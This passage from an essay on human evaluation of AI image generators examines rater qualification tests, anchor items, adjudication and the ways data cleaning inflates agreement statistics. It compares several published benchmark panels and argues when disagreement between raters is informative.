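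The same problem affects every panel that organisers observe only while their checks are running. Suppose an image panel's average strictness changes by 0.1 points over three months of weekly tests. The organisers can report that drift, but not how much more the tests prevented. Without the tests, strictness might have changed by 0.5 points, in which case they prevented most of the drift, or by the same 0.1 points, in which case they prevented none.

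Randomly assigning whole teams, with leaders who do not share results, would reduce contamination but require more raters. Members of a team tend to be similar, so each one adds less information than an unrelated rater would. In Palermo's data, about a fifth of the variation in raters' average accuracy came from differences between teams, which had about 14 members each. With teams like these, an experiment on accuracy would need roughly 3.5 times as many raters as one that assigned individuals and had no contamination.

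A single panel of 22 people cannot do that. A small panel could instead give each rater individual feedback through the rating software and ask raters not to discuss it. It could also choose at random which months include feedback, but anything raters learned in one month would carry over into the next and make the feedback look less useful than it was.

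## What published image-rating panels did and reported

Until recently, text-to-image papers seldom reported whether anyone had checked their raters. Otani and colleagues found no figures for agreement between raters in their survey of computer-vision conference papers from 2017 to 2022 and a few later ones. Of the 20 papers with human ratings, 18 gave the number of images, but only four gave the number of ratings per image. Most mentioned no entry requirements for raters, and many used fewer than 100 images per model.

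Some recent papers describe their panels in much more detail. *KnowVis* has one of the clearest descriptions and shows how the checks work together.

### One pipeline from training to final score

*KnowVis* tests whether generated images get facts about the world right. An automatic judge checks the facts, and people rate image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. The human part has six steps:

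1. Raters learn the definitions and the scoring guide, and study typical examples and borderline cases.
2. They rate a varied pilot set, discuss their disagreements and refine the rules for borderline cases.
3. They take a qualification test against reference annotations. Only those who pass may continue.
4. Three raters score each image without seeing one another's scores.
5. Organisers compute agreement from these first scores.
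6. Organisers combine the scores by rules that they fixed before the rating began. The rule depends on the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores.

| Gap between highest and lowest score | Example | Share of ratings | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 4, 4 | 57.02% | The score stands |
| One point | 4, 4, 5 | 30.17% | A fixed rule combines the scores |
| Two points or more | 2, 4, 4 | 12.81% | Review and adjudication |

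The scoring guide separates questions that raters could easily confuse. For example, a factual error alone does not lower the image-quality score. If a prompt asks for a torii, the gate of a Japanese shrine, and the model draws a sharp, well-formed Chinese archway, the image can still get 5 for quality but should lose points for overall satisfaction.

Krippendorff's alpha for the first scores was 0.7172. The paper does not specify which version of alpha this is, but it cannot be the one for unordered categories. The table implies that at least 28.7% of the pairs of scores differ, so that version could not exceed 0.64 on a five-point scale. The reported alpha must therefore count a one-point gap as a smaller disagreement than a three-point gap. It also covers all three questions together, so agreement on aesthetics, for example, could be much lower.

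The paper doesn't give the length or pass mark of the qualification test, and it doesn't mention hidden items or re-certification. If all three raters of an image had become stricter together, none of the steps would have detected it.

### Six panels compared

The other panels had different tasks. The 17 raters for *SIQA* scored scientific images in sessions of about an hour, with at least half an hour of rest between them. For *TIQA*, about 4,500 people gave more than 500,000 ratings of how well image generators drew lettering. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) collected choices between pairs of images to train an automatic judge. *AGIDefect-4K* (Sheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had experts find and outline defects. The 15 experts for *Evaluating the Evaluators* wrote questions about images and agreed on the answers.

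In the table, "none mentioned" means that the paper's account of its rating procedure describes no checks. The panel may still have used some.

| Panel | Entry test | Hidden items | Re-check or rule for disputes | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KnowVis* | Test against reference annotations | None mentioned | Review of scores two or more points apart | Alpha 0.72, before review |
| *SIQA* | 30 images, rank correlation above 0.8 | None mentioned | None mentioned for expert scores | None mentioned |
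| *TIQA* | 8 of 10 answers correct | Control questions in every batch | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Ma and colleagues, *HPSv3* | 16 of 20 pairs correct | None mentioned | Only pairs above 95% confidence used for training | 76.5% "convergence" |
| Sheng and colleagues | Training, but no test mentioned | None mentioned | Two more raters settle disputed images | 92.3% initial agreement |
| *Evaluating the Evaluators* | Training, but no test mentioned | None mentioned | At least three other experts review every item | None mentioned |

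Only *TIQA* mentions hidden items, and none of the six papers mentions re-certification. Three report a measure of agreement, compared with none of the papers in the survey by Otani and colleagues. This difference does not show that reporting has improved in general, because the six were selected for their detailed descriptions.

Re-checks also differ in what happens after a failure. *SIQA* had several AI models vote on the answers to its training questions, and experts inspected a random sample. When they found a systematic problem in a batch, the same procedure produced new answers, so the models could easily have repeated the mistake. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of generated videos, has a better rule. Organisers inspect 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected answers are wrong, a different rater redoes the whole batch. Even so, a batch of 100 answers with 20 errors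 has about an 18% chance of passing, because the sample of 20 may contain only two errors or fewer.

*MultiWorldBench* also starts each rater with 30 sample items. Organisers discuss wrong or unclear answers with the rater, but there is no stated pass mark, so this is closer to training than to a qualification test.

### Making the reliability figures comparable

The three agreement figures in the table are on different scales. The 92.3% for *AGIDefect-4K* comes from its first stage, where at least four raters judged whether each image had a defect. This figure is probably the share of images on which they all agreed, since only the remaining images went to two more raters.

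Converting the 92.3% unanimity to alpha requires the share of defective images, which is 75% in the finished collection. With four raters per image, that share gives an alpha between 0.86, if all disputed images split 2–2, and 0.90, if all split 3–1. But Sheng and colleagues also report defect rates of 4.5% to 15.2% for leading generators, so raters may have screened a larger pool in which most images had no defect. If only 10% of the images were defective, the same unanimity would give an alpha of 0.71 to 0.79.

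The figure also covers only the simplest question. At least three raters then outlined the defects in each defective image, described them and scored the image. A three-person panel discarded annotations it considered unreasonable, and the final outline covers every area marked in the rest. The paper does not report how closely the original outlines matched. Agreement on the outlines may well have been lower, because more than 85% of the defects cover less than 5% of the image.

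*HPSv3* reports a "convergence" of 76.5% but does not define the term. It is more likely to be the chance that two raters agree, which would be 50% with random clicking, than the average share of raters who chose the more popular image. The second reading is unlikely because ten people clicking at random would give an average share of 62%, yet the paper reports a convergence of 59.9% for an earlier collection with ten raters per pair.

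On that reading, 76.5% corresponds to an alpha of about (0.765 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.53. The paper describes this agreement as strong, but it is below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires for tentative conclusions. However, each pair had 9 to 19 raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for the combined ratings of nine, so the combined result can be dependable even though individual raters often disagree.

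The same definition shows how hard the entry test was. Twenty professional artists had judged the 600 test pairs with a convergence of 80%. If any two artists agree 80% of the time, one artist will match the majority on 80% to 89% of pairs, depending on how the disagreements are spread. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, an equally good artist would pass between 63% and 93% of the time, so the test may have turned away up to 37% of candidates as good as the artists who set the answers.

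*TIQA* refers readers to an appendix for inter-rater agreement, but the appendix section on rating statistics gives no figure. The minimum reliability of its average scores can still be estimated from the results of its automatic scorer, which correlated at 0.942 with averages of about 50 ratings. A scorer cannot predict raters' random errors on images it has not seen, so this correlation cannot exceed the square root of the averages' reliability, which must therefore be at least 0.942², or 0.89. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that requires a reliability of only 0.14 for a single rater, so the averages may be reliable mainly because each combines so many ratings.

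*TIQA* also tested whether raters followed the instruction to judge how well letters were drawn and ignore what they spelled. No agreement statistic can show this. The researchers had five image generators draw the word "world", the scrambled word "wrodl" and the invented word "wuzxh", and kept only images in which a text-recognition program read exactly the requested letters. The three sets of scores largely overlapped and had similar averages. With at most 25 images per word, the test could have missed a small bias, but it should have exposed raters who marked down misspellings. Other panels could adapt this test, for example by showing the same image with two different prompts to see whether the prompt affects image-quality scores.

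### Anchors in every batch

*ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) describes a more regular anchor scheme than any of the six panels. Seven trained raters outlined the shadows in 4,500 aerial photographs of American cities. Every batch of 100 images included five anchors with fixed reference outlines. Tracking Cohen's kappa between a rater's outlines and the references from batch to batch showed whether the rater was drifting.

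Kappa here compares individual pixels. Suppose shadows cover 20% of an anchor image. One rater draws all of them slightly too wide and marks 22% of the image. Another misses one building's shadow and marks only 15%.

| | Pixels that match the reference | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows drawn too wide | 98% | 0.94 |
| One shadow missed | 95% | 0.83 |

Both raters match the reference on at least 95% of pixels, but their kappa values differ clearly. Outlines also provide more information per anchor than a single score. Five outlines can show whether a rater marks too large an area, misses small areas or misreads dark surfaces as shadows, while five scores from 1 to 5 reveal little about the rater. If the seven raters shared the work equally, each saw more than 30 anchors. An image panel whose raters mark flawed regions could use the same scheme with almost no changes.

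After the first phase, Mittal and colleagues trained a model on the raters' outlines, and the raters then corrected the model's suggestions instead of drawing outlines from scratch. This saves time, but the suggestions may influence raters the way a visible first score influences an inspector. In the last phase, the organisers compared all the outlines with the final model's predictions and sent disagreements to adjudication. Because the model had learned from the same raters, it may have shared any mistake that most of them made.

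### Why the figures do not measure the checks

Otani and colleagues compared different entry filters in their pilot, but none of these papers compares its panel with a similar one that lacked a particular check. Without such a comparison, an alpha of 0.72 can't show whether the entry test helped a lot or not at all.

Comparing panels doesn't show how entry tests affect agreement, because the panels did different tasks. *HPSv3* had a demanding entry test and reported 76.5% agreement on which of two images people prefer. *AGIDefect-4K* mentions no test and reported 92.3% agreement on whether an image contained a defect. The two percentages also seem to measure different things.

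Even similar tasks can differ too much for their agreement rates to be compared. Ma and colleagues compare the convergence of 76.5% in their collection with 59.9% in its predecessor, and take the rise as evidence of better construction. Better raters could explain the rise, but so could the high-quality photographs and images from newer generators that were added to the new collection. A choice between an excellent photograph and a poor generated image is easy, so adding such pairs raises agreement even if the raters stay the same.

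*KnowVis* used training, a pilot, discussion, a test and detailed scoring guides before the ratings that counted, so its published alpha doesn't show how much each step contributed. The guides alone might have produced an alpha of 0.70, in which case the other four steps added almost nothing, or 0.40, in which case they were essential.

The number of people a check removes doesn't measure how much the check improves the ratings. In *KonIQ-10k* (2020), a collection of ordinary photographs with crowd ratings, an entry quiz reduced the number of workers from 2,302 to 1,749 (24%), and checks during the work reduced it to 1,648 (6% of those remaining). The later checks may have been less useful than the quiz, or they may have caught the few people who would have done the most damage. People who fail an entry quiz never rate the main images, so they have no scores to compare with those of people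 who pass. A panel could measure the quiz's effect by letting a random sample of failed candidates rate some images and keeping their scores separate.

### How adjudication and exclusion raise agreement

Organisers can raise a panel's agreement figure without improving its ratings by calculating it after they settle disputes, remove unusual scores or leave out difficult images. *KnowVis* reports a second exercise in enough detail to show the size of this effect. Five people independently marked 288 statements about images as true or false. All five agreed on 238 statements, four agreed on 29, and the other 21 split three to two. Alpha was 0.766, and the table shows it recalculated from the same votes after some common kinds of cleaning.

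| Answers included | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All the original answers | 0.77 |
| The 21 statements with a 3–2 split left out | 0.87 |
| The single dissenting answer removed from each 4–1 split | 0.87 |
| The 3–2 splits discussed until everyone accepts the majority answer | 0.89 |
| The 3–2 splits left out and the dissenting answers removed from the 4–1 splits | 1.00 |

Removing the single dissenters or making everyone accept the majority raises alpha from below 0.80 to well above it, but the final labels stay as accurate as before because the cleaning does not change the majority answer to any remaining statement. Discussion can correct mistakes when a minority persuades the others, but the agreement afterwards does not show whether that happened.

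The same thing could have happened with the 1-to-5 scores in *KnowVis*. Suppose that alpha uses squared differences, that no disputed scores were more than two points apart, and that review hardly changes the overall spread of scores. If the reviewers had brought each disputed set of scores to within one point, alpha would have risen from 0.72 to between 0.82 and 0.85, or to between 0.88 and 0.90 if everyone had accepted a single score. The reported alpha would then have been in Krippendorff's satisfactory range, which the three people had not reached working alone. The pre-review figure is more useful because it describes how reliably a similar group would rate new images without discussion.

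That figure is imperfect too, because all the raters saw evidence from the automatic judge, which may have raised it. The pilot discussions also taught raters a common interpretation, but that is a legitimate aim of training.

Removing outlying scores can make the final scores worse. Suppose three equally good raters score each image, their random errors are normally distributed, and alpha is 0.40. The organisers then drop the score furthest from the other two.

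| | All three scores | The two closest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Typical error of the average, if one rating has an error of 0.9 points | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The two remaining scores agree because the organisers kept the two that were closest together. Their average is less accurate than the average of all three, since the dropped score was often a valid correction to the others. Dropping the score would improve the average if the rater had clicked at random. Alpha rises in both cases, so organisers cannot use it to check whether they were right to drop the score.

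Trimming is safer when each image has many ratings. *TIQA* discards the five lowest and five highest of the 50 ratings and averages the remaining 40. The paper describes this as trimming 5% at each end, but it is 10%. Trimming protects the average from a few careless raters with little downside, but it would still distort a measure of agreement, because removing a tenth of normally distributed ratings at each end reduces their variance by 56%.

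Excluding whole raters has a similar effect if organisers exclude those who agree least with the group. For its 8,400 training images, *SIQA* used only the raters whose scores had the highest rank correlation on the 2,100 benchmark images. With so many images, luck probably played little part in the selection, and careless raters would have done badly. But the rule also favours people with typical opinions, so high agreement among them would not show that other scientists would give the same scores.

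The third way to raise agreement is to leave out disputed images. Suppose ten people judge each pair of images and organisers keep only pairs with at least nine votes for the same image. If opinion on every pair is really divided 60 to 40, about one pair in 21 will pass by chance. Two of the ten raters, picked at random, would agree on at least 80% of the remaining pairs, compared with 52% of all pairs.

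Ma and colleagues trained their automatic judge only on pairs above 95% confidence, which is reasonable if the aim is to teach it clear preferences. Their 76.5% figure probably describes the pairs before this selection, since pairs that met the paper's 90% agreement threshold would have a convergence of at least 80%. A judge that performs well on clear pairs may still do badly when two good models produce similar images, which is when developers most need help.

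Organisers can also deal with disputes by collecting more ratings, as *EvalMuse-40K* did when it increased the number from three to six for disputed images. The extra ratings make the average more precise. Agreement is easier to interpret when it is computed from only the first three ratings of each image, because using all the ratings would give disputed images more weight.

### Whether other experts accept the settled answers

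Two adjudicators might decide the same item differently, although panels often treat an adjudicated label as the correct answer. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) tested this with errors in medical texts. The adjudicators often agreed, but their alpha was low, partly because one answer was much more common than the other. The paper recommends treating adjudicated labels as one more view of the data instead of the final truth. Most projects can't compare adjudicators this way because they adjudicate each item only once.

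*Evaluating the Evaluators* presents a different test for images. Five experts who had not helped build the collection answered some of its questions, and the paper reports the best and worst experts' results.

| Questions about | Worst outside expert | Best outside expert | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the image | 79.6% | 80.6% | 26.7% |
| Visual quality | 65.0% | 66.3% | 35.1% |
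| Whether the image looks authentic | 68.1% | 72.9% | 48.1% |
| Harmful or biased content | 89.1% | 90.1% | 40.3% |

On visual quality, even the best outside expert disagreed with about a third of the answers that the 15 experts had settled on. In these cases, the settled answer may be the doubtful one. Many of the authenticity questions, however, ask whether an image is real or generated. The image's known origin determines the answer, so an expert who disagrees with it is wrong.

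Results from AI models suggest that the settled answers on quality are not arbitrary. One model that had never seen the collection matched 75.3% of them, more than any of the outside experts did. Training another model on the experts' answers raised its match rate from 72.8% to 80.4%. The models may have learned to use clues in the wording of the questions, but the gain from training also suggests that the 15 experts shared conventions that an outsider would not know. The outside experts' lower scores on quality therefore probably reflect both lapses and unfamiliarity with those conventions.

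## Cases in which disagreement between raters is informative

Critics of screening object that it may raise agreement simply by narrowing the range of opinions on the panel, because an unusual opinion looks the same as an error when organisers compare ratings with reference scores.

A qualification test can exclude careful raters because they hold a minority view. Suppose 100 equally careful candidates judge whether each of 20 test images is offensive. Seventy share the organisers' view of all 20 images, and the other 30 hold the opposite view of four. Everyone reports their own view correctly 90% of the time, and passing requires at least 16 answers that match the organisers'. About 96% of the majority pass but only 31% of the minority do, so the minority falls from 30% of the candidates to 12% of the panel. On images like the four disputed ones, two randomly chosen panel members agree 68%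 of the time, compared with 55% for two randomly chosen candidates, even though the panel is no more careful than the candidates were.

The screening for *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for sentiment and emotion, is open to this objection. The organisers picked about 400 texts at random as known-answer items, told annotators about their "mistakes", and discarded all the labels of anyone who scored below 70%. A random selection probably includes some texts that one careful reader finds sad and another finds angry.

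A rater who disagrees with the others may be right about a problem they miss. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A test based on the returning annotators' answers would probably have excluded the newcomer. The percentages alone don't show whether the newcomer misunderstood the guidelines or the other two overlooked mild stigma.

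### The same criteria without the community's context

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 27 people, who were either blind or partially sighted people in Britain or residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed how images should show six objects that matter to their communities. The researchers turned the points of agreement into yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to count as appropriate.

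For each object, the researcher who had run the workshops judged 50 generated images. A colleague who had not worked with the participants then judged the same images using the same written criteria. The last column of the table shows how often the two would have agreed if the colleague had rejected every image.

| Object | Images the workshop researcher accepted | Agreement with the colleague | Agreement if the colleague had rejected everything |
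|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect agreement on the boat shows only that both annotators rejected all 50 images. Far more of the guide cane images were good enough to accept, so the annotators had more chances to disagree.

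One criterion for the cane was that its body "must have sections that are a white color". The workshop researcher meant that one white section was enough, but the colleague thought there had to be at least two. They agreed on this criterion for 88% of the 50 images. The workshop researcher had passed all of them, so the colleague must have failed six. They reached different overall verdicts on 18 canes, so the misreading explains at most a third of those disagreements. Annotators also differed over vaguer questions, such as whether a cane's pattern was "too decorative".

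Overall verdicts can hide even larger differences on individual criteria. Annotators agreed only 58% of the time on whether a saree had "heavy" embellishment. The colleague allowed none, while workshop participants accepted a decorated gold border. Yet the verdicts differed on only three of the 50 sarees, because most of the others failed for another reason. A panel that uses several criteria should therefore report agreement on each one.

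The study can't show how much the community's context mattered by itself. The workshop researcher had also written the criteria, and a community member who had missed the workshops might have misread "sections" too.

### Missing facts and different values

Clearer wording or a few example images would probably have prevented both misreadings. Training can also teach raters about the objects in the images. For example, a band of red tape on a cane often means the user is deafblind, and a rater who doesn't know this might mark the tape as a flaw.

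Workshop participants disagreed about whether a cane with red tape should represent guide canes in general, and no amount of training would make either side correct. Johnson and colleagues left this and other disputed questions out of their criteria, and they acknowledge that doing so risks repeating the dominant view. In the workshops, participants disagreed about 33% of the images overall, ranging from 13% for the boat to 63% for the board game.

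Organisers can often tell why raters disagree by giving them the relevant fact and asking them to score the image again. If the scores converge, some raters probably lacked information; otherwise, the raters probably value different things. Organisers should not reveal the score they expect, because raters may simply give that score.

Repeated items also help, since people are more likely to repeat a considered opinion than a slip. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six people rated some images again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.788 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.673 between different people. If these figures apply to all the raters, about a third of the variation that raters did not share was stable personal judgment, and the rest was inconsistency. Opinions can also change over months, as may have happened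 with the community lead in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*.

### Professionals comparing strong models

Disagreement may become more common as image generators improve and obvious flaws disappear. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a blind test in which 13 production professionals made 863 pairwise choices across 48 commercial scenes. They compared real photographs with images from three generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

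When the professionals judged which image was more plausible as a photograph, they chose real photographs over GPT Image 2's images 51.7% of the time, and the confidence interval included 50%. If the 863 choices were spread evenly over the six possible pairings, each pairing had about 144, for a margin of about ±8 percentage points. Even if all 863 were for this pairing, the margin would have been ±3.3 points. Confirming a true preference of 51.7% would take about 9,100 choices, by the formula for pairwise tests given earlier.

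An even split can occur even when the professionals agree with one another. Photographs would win about half the votes if everyone were undecided on every scene, if half the professionals always preferred photographs and the rest never did, or if all 13 agreed on every scene but favoured the photograph in only half of them. Telling these cases apart requires votes broken down by scene and by person.

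Rebules suggests that one image may follow the brief more closely while another looks more like a photograph. This is plausible, and it would explain why a single ranking is hard to interpret. GPT Image 2 ranked above photographs when all the comparisons were combined, but had no clear lead over them in the direct comparison. A combined ranking also uses indirect evidence, such as how GPT Image 2 and the photographs each did against another model, and it makes sense only if quality lies on a single scale.

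Everypixel, which ran the test, sells image services and offers these generators to its customers. It therefore benefits from the conclusions that generated images rival photographs and that professionals need several models. Its motives don't change the size of the margins, but its choice of scenes and images could have affected the results.

### Whether to keep disagreement or settle it

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should treat plausible differences between annotators as variation, not error. It avoids the word "disagreement" because the word implies that the views can't all hold. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines noise as a label that does not match the rater's own true judgment, perhaps because the rater was tired. This definition covers random clicks but not minority opinions.

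*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on what a narrow panel can miss. In the study, 637 online raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity judged how harmful 1,000 generated images were when paired with their prompts. Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24. In simulations with five ratings per image, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other raters would usually have passed as safe. Raters trained in safety policy also missed many of the bias problems that the 637 online raters reported.

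The sample exaggerates both effects, because the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters. On 366 of the 1,000 images, all five policy raters had disagreed with the person who submitted the image as unsafe. Demographic groups also differed less than these results might suggest. The probability that a Black rater would give a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. Recruiting one person from each group would therefore not capture the range of opinion.

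*EditScore* (2025), which covers edited images, gives reasons for holding raters to a single standard. It favours specific, objective criteria over general impressions, and it found that pairs of annotators did better than individuals. It attributes this to how easily one person overlooks a subtle distortion in the background. If a colleague points out a bent window frame, there is no reason to keep the first rater's "no distortion" as a minority opinion. The pairs' rankings matched the majority vote more than 97% of the time on average, but that vote combined all the available annotations, so it probably included the pairs' own.

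Both positions are reasonable, but for different questions. A guide from OpenAI makes a similar division, starting with "non-negotiable correctness" and using preference labels for subjective quality. It also covers matching a brand's style. Style is a matter of taste, but a single standard makes sense here because a company can decide what its own advertisements should look like.

### Using anchors only for clear cases

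Organisers can answer the objection to screening by using only clear cases with defensible answers as anchors. Such cases exist even for sensitive questions. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), two annotators agreed on 96.0% of labels for whether generated images were hateful, and explicit props such as a noose rarely caused disputes. A third annotator decided the other 4%, so those labels depended on who that person was, and images like these would make poor anchors.

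When raters judge preference, anchor items can still test whether they are paying attention. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) describes a system from the company Rapidata that mixes simple tasks with obvious answers into the ordinary tasks, which ask people which of two images they prefer. Raters' answers to the preference tasks don't count against them.

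Clear anchors need to have different correct answers. Rastogi and colleagues used five attention checks that all showed harmless images, so someone who called everything harmless would pass. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) used only anchors that almost certainly violated common values. It counted annotation quality as satisfactory if annotators flagged more than 95% of them, so someone who flagged everything would also pass.

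Rastogi and colleagues dealt with this by also flagging people who chose "Not harmful" very often. That could flag a sincerely tolerant rater, so reviewers read each flagged person's answers and comments before deciding. Including a few clearly harmful images among the checks would have caught careless raters more directly.

Some projects exclude people without treating a minority opinion as a fault:

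- *PhyGround* (2026), a test of generated videos, removed raters only when several warning signs appeared together. Differing from other raters was one sign. Others were giving constant scores and never playing the videos. The rules still removed 23.3% of raters.
- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a collection of preferences between AI-written answers, asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices. It removed people for repeatedly poor or copied explanations, whichever answer they had preferred.

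Organisers also need to publish how raters' opinions divided. In the Rapidata study, Flux.1 came first for preference with a score of 29.86, ahead of DALL-E 3 with 24.17. Under the study's ranking method, the chance that Flux.1 wins a vote against DALL-E 3 is 29.86 / (29.86 + 24.17), or 55%. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen recommend Flux.1 as the default for most applications, although DALL-E 3 would win about 45% of votes between the two.

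### Whether this works for beauty

Clear cases are scarce when raters judge beauty, so the earlier rule of keeping only pairs where at least nine out of ten votes go to the same image is a risky way to choose anchors. Suppose organisers apply it to 1,000 pairs. On 50 of them, 95% of people really prefer the same image, and on the other 950, opinion is divided 60 to 40.

About 46 of the clear pairs and about 46 of the divided ones would qualify. A careful rater with typical taste would match only 77% of the resulting answers and could easily fail a test with a pass mark of 80%. Showing the qualifying pairs to ten more people and applying the same rule would leave about 42 clear pairs and two divided ones. The organisers would then have about 44 anchors, having collected roughly 10,900 votes.

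Most of those anchors would probably pair an attractive image with an obviously bad one, so they would reveal little about which raters have a good eye. Repeated pairs don't solve this problem, because careful raters may change their minds about two equally attractive images, while someone who always picks the brighter image will look perfectly consistent.

The reply to the objection therefore protects raters with unusual aesthetic taste, but it also lets some poor raters stay, and their votes make opinion look more divided than it is.

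Reporting the spread also takes more ratings than most panels collect. With three raters, a pair that splits opinion 60 to 40 will get a unanimous result 28% of the time. A panel of 22 could all rate the same 100 images and assign three raters to each of the rest. The shared images would take 2,200 ratings. They would show how much tastes differ within the panel, but not how much they differ among the people who will see the pictures.
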